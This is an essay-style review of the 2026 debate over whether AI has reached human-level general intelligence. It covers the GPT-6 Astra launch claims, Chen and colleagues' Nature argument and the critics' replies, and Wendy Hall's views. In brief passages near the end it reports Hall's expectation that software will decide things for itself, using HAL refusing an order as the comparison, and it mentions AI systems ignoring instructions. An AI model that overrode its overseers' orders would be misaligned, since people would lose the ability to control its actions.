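# Whether current AI is close to human-level intelligence: Wendy Hall, the sceptics and the "moving goalposts" dispute

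## The claim that human-level AI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth of human intellectual ability. People disagree about how much breadth and skill AGI requires, and whether physical skills count. Several AI companies have made it their stated goal. In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Nvidia (whose chips the largest AI developers depend on) said that AGI had arrived. Several AI researchers publicly disputed this. Much of the dispute is about the definition, and each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, that is, changing the standard for AGI after seeing the results.

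### What Brockman and Huang said

The claim came with OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. His claims varied in strength. Most cautiously, he guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the release, and said "it might be about this model". He also thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Speaking for himself, he went further and said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI for them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, which cites the Washington Post.

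Brockman conceded at the briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the word no longer triggered anything in a contract (it once had, under an agreement with Microsoft) and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a Swiss report on the launch, adds that he denied there was any sharp, mathematically measurable threshold, and comments that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

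OpenAI itself has been more careful than its president. On its launch page, the company describes advances in computer use, software engineering and science but does not call Astra AGI, as Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said on a podcast days earlier that AGI was a poorly defined term and perhaps an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman's claim of 3 September, though made at a company event, is therefore best read as his own opinion.

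One reason he gave was that the same system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, through the same screens and menus that people use. He also posted that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. But he never said that passing this test, or any other, makes a system AGI.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) covered the post two days later in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang congratulated OpenAI and noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. He named no test either. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* observed that this was his second such announcement of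 the year. In March he had pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, a software agent, and suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia.

Between those two announcements, Huang had dismissed the question. On a call with investors on 26 August, excerpted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*, he said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He preferred to judge AI by whether it does useful work and earns a profit, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising*. The qualification "for many tasks" matters because the G in AGI stands for "general", and a system that matches people on many tasks may still fail on others. Huang also has a clear commercial interest, which does not make him wrong but is a reason to ask for evidence that his post did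 not contain.

Neither man appears to have withdrawn the claim since. Brockman repeated it in an interview with the investment firm a16z, which Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported on 15 September. In November he and Altman talked mainly about control. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, they reject any gradual handover of power to AI systems and do not return to the question of whether AGI exists. On 1 December Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He was predicting something close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people in nearly every intellectual field, which does not address whether Astra is AGI.

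In October a clip circulated in which Huang says that most AI does not understand friction, inertia or cause and effect, which children and pets grasp. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Next AI Frontier* (2026) identified the recording as an old one, so he was not retreating from his position. The clip does show that whether AI counts as AGI depends heavily on whether the definition includes physical sense, since Huang himself has described that as a gap in most systems.

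### The first objections

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, does not accept Astra's result as proof of AGI, the conclusion that Brockman's post invited. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The foundation's reason, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, is that the test environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

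Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra's abilities were so broad. Within days of the launch, he told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Anyone with access to the model can try to test this prediction, which is not true of a "spiritual concept". But Walsh holds Astra to the widest standard available, *all* human cognitive abilities, and a defender of the claim could reply that nobody ever agreed on that standard.

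Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to a CNA summary on 16 September. His company defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A system that could do office work, even at superhuman speed, would not meet that definition unless it also had the rest of those capabilities. Legg works for a competitor of OpenAI, so he too has an interest, but he is unlikely to think AGI fanciful, since he was launching an institute to study its deployment.

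Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims for language models, objected that a conclusion this large needs a clear definition of AGI and convincing evidence that a system meets it, as UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports. Brockman and Huang had supplied neither. The objection leaves open whether Astra is AGI and concerns only whether anyone was justified in announcing it that week.

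### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Astra is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals. Such a model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and produces a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

Before training, the model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. Engineers run passages from an enormous collection of text through the network, and at each point a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is zero if the model was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the right token a one in two chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a one in a hundred chance. The program then adjusts the weights slightly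 to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar and facts without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that guessing the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

A model fresh from this stage mainly continues text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings until it follows instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose solutions a program can check, such as sums or code that has to run, and the training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI credits the new model to advances in pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, the work of making a model do what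 people intend. The common remark that these systems "only predict the next word" accurately describes how they produce text and how their training begins, but it leaves out the later stages, which reward results.

An agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it act. The harness gives the model a goal and a picture or description of the screen. The model writes an action, such as a click or a command, and the harness carries it out and shows the model the result. This repeats until the job ends. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. The model's weights normally don't change during such work. The harness keeps what the agent learns in text and notes, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

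Developers measure all this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let people compare systems with one another and, if human volunteers have done the same tasks, with people. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. According to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%, according to Goldstuck.

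These large gains show that Astra is a better office agent than the model before it, but comparing it with an office worker would require the worker's score. The harness also matters, since Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one and 99.9% with another. At launch, most of the headline figures came from OpenAI itself, and no comprehensive independent evaluation was yet available, as Blick cautioned.

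High scores on several hard benchmarks also fall short of establishing AGI, because they show a high level of ability only in the areas tested. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. The idea of AGI is that one system can carry its knowledge and reasoning from field to field, where older AI needed a separate program for each. Musser treats generality and level of ability as two separate dimensions. The first large language models, unlike the calculator, were broad but rather poor. Someone who cares mainly about breadth could therefore say that AGI arrived years ago, while someone who requires expert skill in every field will want far more than Astra has shown, and is perhaps asking for superintelligence.

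### Three questions and four positions

People who argue about Astra often conflate three questions: whether AGI is here, whether it is near, and whether today's kind of system, a large language model with further training and tools, can lead to it. Each question depends on different evidence, and answering one does not settle the others.

Whether AGI is already here depends on what existing systems can do and how AGI is defined. A forecast that it is near can also draw on the speed of improvement, so the jump on AutomationBench is better evidence that AGI is coming than that it has arrived. OpenAI's leaders have made both claims. PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI* reports that in late August the company expected it might have an internal system that Altman would call AGI by the end of 2026. Within a week, Brockman was saying "we're there".

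The remaining question is whether the design of today's AI can lead to AGI. A researcher may think language models are a dead end and still expect AGI soon by another route, or may expect language models to get there in thirty years. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness complains that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. Musser presents this as a reason to deny that today's machines are general, but it is stronger as a criticism of how they learn. Bach's complaint is close to decisive if AGI means learning as efficiently as people do, but the amount of training data is irrelevant if AGI means only matching what people can do.

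On the dispute as a whole, four positions have formed:

- AGI is already here, as Brockman and Huang say, and as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has argued since 2023 on the ground that mastering language opens the way to an unlimited range of tasks.
- Current systems lack abilities essential to general intelligence, which is the view of Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, who uses Astra, finds that it speeds up his work and misses in it any creative spark.
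- AGI is not a scientific concept, so that nobody can establish its arrival; Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, comes close to this when she says that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra against.
- AGI is not here but is near, the position of Legg, who rejects the September claims and still gives even odds on a "minimal" form of AGI by 2028.

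## The case that current AI is already at human level

Brockman and Huang gave little argument when they announced AGI, but four academics had published one seven months earlier. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks studies the ethics and policy of AI.

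Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar claim about that year's much weaker chatbots in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that later machines far surpassed but that still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of task. Unlike older AI, a language model will attempt a new task if the user describes it in words or gives a few worked examples, with no change to the model's weights. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig particularly emphasized this ability, called in-context learning, because it lets a model do things its designers never envisioned. They readily acknowledged flaws such as invented court cases and mistakes in simple arithmetic. Chen and colleagues go further and claim that models are not only broad but now about as good as people.

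### The argument step by step

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that this requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one.

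They then reject four common requirements for AGI. They argue that it need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It need not be able to do everything, since no person can. Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but we still consider them intelligent. It need not work like a human brain, which is only one possible design. It need not surpass people, because that would be superintelligence.

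The case depends heavily on these exclusions. Chen and colleagues could answer Toby Walsh's demand for *all* human cognitive abilities by saying that no human has all of them either. But comparing the model with one fallible adult does not answer his prediction about eight-year-olds, since nearly every adult can do what an eight-year-old can. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) reject any comparison with an individual, because they regard human intelligence as social, embodied and collective.

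Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to require the third because hardly any people reach it. They argue that no single test is decisive but that the evidence accumulates, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

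To get from this evidence to their conclusion, they need an inference to the best explanation. This means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. Nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. We hear a colleague talk sensibly and watch her solve problems, and the best explanation is that she understands what she is doing. Put together, the argument runs like this:

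1. People have general intelligence, although no person is perfect or able to do everything.
2. We attribute it to a person because it best explains what that person says and does.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models show behaviour as broad and as competent as that of people we call generally intelligent.
5. So we should conclude that these models have general intelligence.

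Critics who cite test results mostly attack step 4, while the philosophers who replied to the comment mostly attack step 3. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), an earlier philosophical paper, defends a more cautious form of step 3, in which we may attribute a mind to a system that behaves as if it has one unless we find a "defeater", a fact that undermines the behaviour as evidence. Most of the ten objections that Chen and colleagues discuss are proposed defeaters.

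### "Only patterns in text"

The best-known objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues can answer that prediction with results. Their critic Vannacci summarises the evidence in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*: models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and transfer skills between distant subjects. If critics then ask for a revolutionary discovery, Chen and colleagues reply that we don't ask this of individual people.

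Some critics make the objection more precise by saying that models can interpolate, or handle cases that lie between examples they have already seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond those examples. A contributor to the discussion in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, said that a model could write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, because it has examples of both to work between, but could not have written "Eleanor Rigby".

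Another contributor, who has written a book on such questions, replied that the distinction is hard to apply to systems of this size. If a new case has a 99% chance of falling within the range of earlier cases on any one measurement, its chance of doing so on all of 1,000 independent measurements is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Language models work with inputs of very many dimensions, so almost every new input counts as extrapolation in this sense. He also pointed to "induction heads", small circuits that researchers at Anthropic found inside language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. This general procedure works on sequences that the model has never seen.

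This seems to me a good answer to the claim that models can *only* repeat or blend what they have read, though it doesn't show how far their ability to handle new problems extends.

A related objection is that models understand only words. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, pointed out that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A model trained on those opinions never sees such reasons, and law professors find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. One contributor asked whether this shows a lack of intelligence or only a lack of information. I think it is mostly a lack of information, because a brilliant person who had read only court opinions would be in the same position. But Leiter's example shows that a system can handle the written record of an activity very well and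 still miss part of the activity.

Models now also train on images and sound, which weakens the objection. Gary Smith, a statistician, had asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the possum well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. A contributor who works on computer vision thought this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had often joined a separately trained image system to the language model and the join lost detail. He expected models to pass the test within one to three years. If he is right, the labelling errors came from a particular design and don't show a limit of language models in general.

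### World models, bodies and agency

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change. Critics say that language models lack one and so cannot really understand what they write about. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. By that definition, a language model that can explain what happens to a candle under a jar, and what would happen if the jar had a hole in it, would have a world model of candles.

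This reply depends on a very generous definition. Ali Hasan pointed out, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that it conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room and that Chen and colleagues do not address the conflict. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following written rules, without understanding his answers. Even if one rejects Searle's conclusion, correct answers about candles could come from a representation of flame and air, or from having read a great deal about candles. To tell these apart, researchers must either ask questions that no text has covered or look inside the model. They have done both, and the contributor who raised induction heads cited findings on each side.

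Chen and colleagues answer the objection that AI lacks a body with counterexamples. We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without any loss of intelligence. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought the Hawking example unfair because Hawking had a body throughout his life. He added that the serious version of the objection is that an intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings and adapt. Agents such as Astra partly meet that requirement, since they respond to the results of their actions, although their weights normally stay fixed.

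Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the argument of Chen and colleagues, who define general intelligence by the tasks that *humans* can do but call it "anthropocentric bias" to count tasks that involve the body. They could reply that controlling one's limbs is not a cognitive task, or that it is one of the few that their phrase "almost all" leaves out. Either reply is defensible, but each means choosing a definition of AGI on which current systems do better.

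Chen and colleagues agree that current models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires such independence. They argue that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that gives accurate answers when asked, would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate question.

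One contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion objected that generality itself requires agency. In a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence must work out what is worth doing. On this view, a system without that ability is a very versatile tool, and the general intelligence belongs to the person who uses it. The contributor who had defended models against the charge of interpolation replied that models already set themselves subgoals while working on a problem. He thought that companies, which want predictable products, had chosen not to give models final goals, and he cited research on agents that generate their own goals.

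I think Chen and colleagues are right that intelligence doesn't require ambition. An employee who never proposes a project but handles any assignment well is intelligent. But real assignments are often vague, and a good employee works out what her manager needs and notices when the task as stated is a mistake. An oracle could answer clear questions accurately without being able to do that. This part of the objection still holds, and researchers can test it without settling whether a model has goals of its own.

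### Hallucination and the remaining objections

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, an error called hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucination is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases and often state the resulting errors confidently. They argue that such errors shouldn't rule out human-level intelligence in machines, since they don't in people.

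Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that this plays on the word "hallucinate". In her view a model picks the wrong statistical association, and so makes mistakes quite unlike human ones. Another commenter more usefully compared models with a philosophy professor, who can say roughly where her knowledge is weak when asked specific questions. One could then check whether she makes more errors there. The commenter claimed that a model's errors, by contrast, are completely unpredictable. That is probably too strong, but the comparison separates how often a reasoner is wrong from whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, which Chen and colleagues do not distinguish. A system could be wrong as often as a person and still have human-level intelligence. Being unable to tell when it is likely to be wrong is a more serious defect, because a reasoner needs to know when to check.

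They also discuss the complaint, which Joscha Bach shares, that models learn inefficiently. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to become one can play as well as one who took a single year. That answer should satisfy anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do, but not Freschi, who points out that an infant hears far less language than a model is trained on.

The remaining objections carry less weight. Some critics say that AI has not yet brought enough economic benefit, but Chen and colleagues reply that profit may result from intelligence but doesn't define it. Others find the intelligence of models too alien to count, and Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence need not take a human form. Some critics also say that models have no sense of self. At Daily Nous, David Duffy compared models to patients with neurological conditions who may be unable to recall earlier conversations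 but are still generally intelligent. Asking the models would not help, because developers had trained ChatGPT and Bard to answer that they are not conscious, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig noted.

### The reply by Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro

Gary Marcus dismissed the 2023 essay within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). In 2026 he answered the *Nature* comment with two researchers in Italy, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro. *Nature* printed their short letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and Marcus posted a longer version by all three, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, but their main objection is to inferring intelligence from performance.

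They argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, and that what matters is what happens when conditions change. Their classic example is a 1964 psychology experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, which is real generalisation. A pigeon and a human volunteer would get similar marks on a simple test, yet nobody infers that the pigeon can reason flexibly about people in other settings.

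Quattrociocchi and colleagues find the same gap in language models. They cite medical research in which models kept giving accurate answers after the experimenters removed key inputs, but became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. The first result is more telling, because a model that can answer a question about a patient without information the answer depends on must be using some other cue. Its score therefore does not measure medical reasoning.

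They also describe a comparison by Quattrociocchi and others of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, published in Scientific American, Quattrociocchi explains that 50 people and six models rated a range of sources and justified their ratings. The ratings often agreed, but people appealed to facts, earlier events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language. When the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a firm verdict even if the material signalled uncertainty.

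I would give the difference in confidence more weight than the written justifications. The justifications are poor evidence of how the models reached their ratings, because a model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer. (People's explanations of their own judgements are not always accurate either.) The difference in confidence shows up in the behaviour itself and could lead to bad decisions. It also supports the point about hallucination, that models are poor at detecting the limits of their knowledge. In *Scientific American*, Quattrociocchi makes the much stronger claim that a model cannot represent truth or check its output against the world. His experiment doesn't establish this, and an agent with a web browser can at least look things up.

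Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from its labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. But firms can be slow to make use of a capable worker, and productivity also depends on costs, regulation and habit. I think Chen and colleagues' reply about profit is sufficient here.

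Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the AI systems of early 2026 lacked persistent goals, reliable reasoning over long tasks, and independence from people who frame the problem and correct the results. This is a claim about performance, so it may not hold for better models, and a critic who relies on it has to check it again with each release.

### Does the inference carry over from people to machines?

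In April, *Nature* printed another letter, *AI and the human mind*, in which Vannacci (2026) argued that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. We do not know in detail how brains produce thought, so we have no rival explanation when a person behaves intelligently. He says we do have one for a language model, because we know that it works by statistical optimisation of token prediction. To establish AGI, he argues, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues do not appear to have answered either letter in print.

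Vannacci is right that an inference to the best explanation depends on the available rivals. But his test is too strict, because everything a computer program does follows from its mechanism, so no program could pass, however intelligent. Similarly, if neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour in terms of neurons, his rule would seem to leave us no reason to call anyone intelligent. The natural response is that explanations in terms of neurons and of understanding can both be true, and the same could hold for a language model's mechanism and its understanding.

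He also assumes that more is known about these models than is the case. Engineers know the training objective and the architecture, but they did not write the procedures that the network learned. Bergen admits in the university's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Knowing that a model predicts the next token does not explain how it finds a proof, just as knowing that natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants does not explain how a crow solves a puzzle. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, say that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the dismissal further.

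Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a stronger objection at Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there could do any task that works through a keyboard, but nobody would think it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but says that we also use what we know about them. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if many people have spent years making imitation apples that might be on the shelf.

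Chen and colleagues can accept the point about the table, since an inference from behaviour may be good without being infallible. Language models also answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance, so they are not tables of stored replies. When another commenter pressed him, Maudlin said that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The point about the apples is harder to dismiss, because developers train language models to produce what people would write. We should therefore expect human-sounding text from them whether or not they understand it.

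A simple formula from probability theory shows how much this matters. Let H be the hypothesis that a candidate has broad competence, and let E be the fact that the candidate passed an exam. Then:

odds of H after the exam = odds of H before the exam × P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people with broad legal competence pass a law exam and 1% of other people do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person is competent by 90. Now suppose a model has trained on thousands of similar questions, so it would have a 60% chance of passing even without broad competence. If it would have a 90% chance with broad competence, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Under the same standard, which step 3 requires, a pass is therefore strong evidence of competence in a person but weak evidence of it in the model.

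Before an exam, we also have grounds to expect understanding from a person that we lack for a language model. Each of us knows from our own case that human behaviour can come with understanding, and other people have the same kind of brain and learned in much the same way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded part of this in 2023, writing that someone who passes a well-designed law exam can usually do many related things, while developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the test.

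The inference carries over, but its strength depends on the kind of behaviour. It is weak for fluent conversation and for a model's remarks about its own feelings, because imitation of human text explains both. It is also weak for exams that resemble the training material. It is much stronger for a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, because there was no answer to imitate. I therefore find the expert-level evidence of Chen and colleagues more persuasive than their appeal to the Turing test, provided the problems really were new.

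To make their case, Chen and colleagues would have to show that models keep performing when the rival explanation predicts failure. One way is to alter familiar tasks. According to a paper listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier models failed on trivially changed versions of puzzles about what another person believes. Such changes should not hurt a generally competent system's performance much more than they hurt people's. Another way is to change a suspected representation inside a model and see whether its answers change as they should. Chen and colleagues point out that we don't open people's heads to check their understanding, but defenders of AGI have no reason to give up evidence merely because it is unavailable for people.

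The critics have to show that the difference in process affects what the system can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish between empirical criticism, that a method won't work, and prescriptive criticism, that a system must also be built in a certain way to count. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are mostly making an empirical criticism. They would need to predict which new problems a system that approximates human text will fail, and then find that the best current models fail them. Maudlin's criticism is prescriptive. He said that no performance could by itself persuade him that such a system was intelligent.

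## What Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge dispute

Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, two prominent British computer scientists, have made their case mostly in lectures and interviews for a general audience. Hall doubts that AGI will arrive by 2030, and Wooldridge sees no clear route to it, though both think today's AI is useful.

### Hall's place in British AI policy

Dame Wendy Hall is Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton. She became known for her work on hypermedia, systems that link text, pictures and sound, and later helped found web science, the study of how the web and society shape each other. She has been president of the British Computer Society and of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international body for computer scientists. By June 2025 she also chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI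 on society, according to Dallaway (2025) in *Professor Dame Wendy Hall*.

Hall's influence on AI policy dates mainly from 2017, when she and Jérôme Pesenti led a review of AI for the British government. She discussed the aftermath in *The Future of AI* (2026), a public dialogue with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom she had wanted as her co-chair. The government set up an Office for AI and an AI Council, and followed with a national strategy in 2021. The government took up her proposals for master's degrees and doctorates but did very little for schools. She said that many countries had copied parts of the strategy and that Singapore "did it better". She complained that Britain no longer has an AI Council or any other independent body to oversee the government's AI unit. She has also served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

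Hall's record means she knows how governments and technology companies behave. It is less of a reason to defer to her on what a particular model can do, because her best-known research is on the web, not machine learning.

### The dialogue with Hassabis

The dialogue was the annual lecture of the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, one of the City of London's guilds. The recording went online on 15 July 2026, but Hall mentioned that London Tech Week, which is normally in June, was a week away. She was therefore speaking about three months before OpenAI released Astra, so her remarks do not assess that model.

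Hassabis gave his company's definition of AGI, which requires all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He uses people as the standard because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. On his definition, AGI must be capable of invention on the level of the best scientists, and he said that today's systems are "nowhere near that". His standard is much stricter than that of Chen and colleagues, who count revolutionary discoveries as superhuman. Hall and Hassabis therefore agreed that AGI had not arrived, but he expected it around 2030 and she did not.

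Hall said that if "some form of something you accept as AGI" came by 2030, the world would have four years to organise global governance of AI. She added that she was personally "not on that side of the fence". (The transcript puts these words under Hassabis's name, but the speaker mentions having served on the UN body, and Hassabis then answers "Wendy" on this point.) Anyone who doubts that AGI will exist by 2030 must also doubt that it exists now, so her remark conflicts with what Brockman and Huang later claimed.

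Hall gave no reason for doubting Demis Hassabis's date for AGI. Just before, she had complained about people who are "just in this for the money or the power" and who will release anything without testing it and say it does everything. Her example was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. By her account, he had gone to Davos to raise money for his company and forecast AGI by the end of the year, while Hassabis tried to rein him in. But distrust of motives cannot be her whole reason for doubting the date, because she rejected Hassabis's forecast even though she said that "if everybody was like Demis we'd be all right".

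Hall does not appear to have accused anyone of moving the goalposts either. Her phrase "something you accept as AGI" comes closest, because it implies that people will disagree about what counts. She also pointed out that she was calling machines "clever" and avoiding the word "intelligence", but did not explain why at that point. In earlier interviews she had likewise called AI "not clever enough" and spoken of intelligence as something people had. She does not keep strictly to this distinction, though. In the same dialogue she called the first AI program she wrote, in 1984 on a BBC Micro home computer, an "intelligent tutoring system", which is the usual name for such software.

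Hall doubts AGI but still worries about AI. She thinks that software will "inevitably" begin to decide things for itself, and compared this to the ship's computer refusing an order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She also recalled Stephen Hawking's warning in 2014 that cleverer machines could end the human race. To deal with such threats, she wants an independent international agency that companies, governments and civil society would join. Her doubts and worries are compatible, because a system that can act on a computer network could do serious harm by ignoring its instructions long before it matched people at everything.

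Hassabis replied that he and Hall were "in total agreement" on the need for international standards and perhaps disagreed only on timing. He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. If Hall was right that it would take longer, he said, that would be better, because society would have more time to prepare. He conceded that some latecomers to the field might care more about money and power, but said that no company wants a catastrophe. He thought governments had to be involved because each company can profit by breaking an agreement that the others keep.

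This is a good argument for preparing early, but it does little to support Hassabis's date. Hall can accept the argument without accepting the date, since a much smaller chance than 50% would also justify preparation. Hassabis had based the date on the resources and brainpower going into AI, while allowing that one or two big breakthroughs might still be needed. By October he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

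### Hall's earlier remarks

Hall was more specific about AI's weaknesses in an interview that two websites published in nearly the same words in June 2025. In the fuller version (Poughia, 2025, in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women*), she says AI should add to what people do and not take over, "because it's not clever enough to take over". Her reasons are that developers train it on biased data, much of the internet is wrong, and it makes things up when it doesn't have the answer, so "we can't trust the answers".

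The interview may be older than its publication date. Hall mentions a meeting between President Biden and technology executives as an example of what was happening "today", and Biden left office in January 2025. So she was probably describing models that companies have since replaced several times. Anyone citing her remark against Astra would have to check how often Astra makes things up.

She also gave these faults as reasons to keep people in charge of decisions, which is a separate issue from whether AI is at human level. Chen and colleagues would reply, as they do about hallucination, that people make mistakes too.

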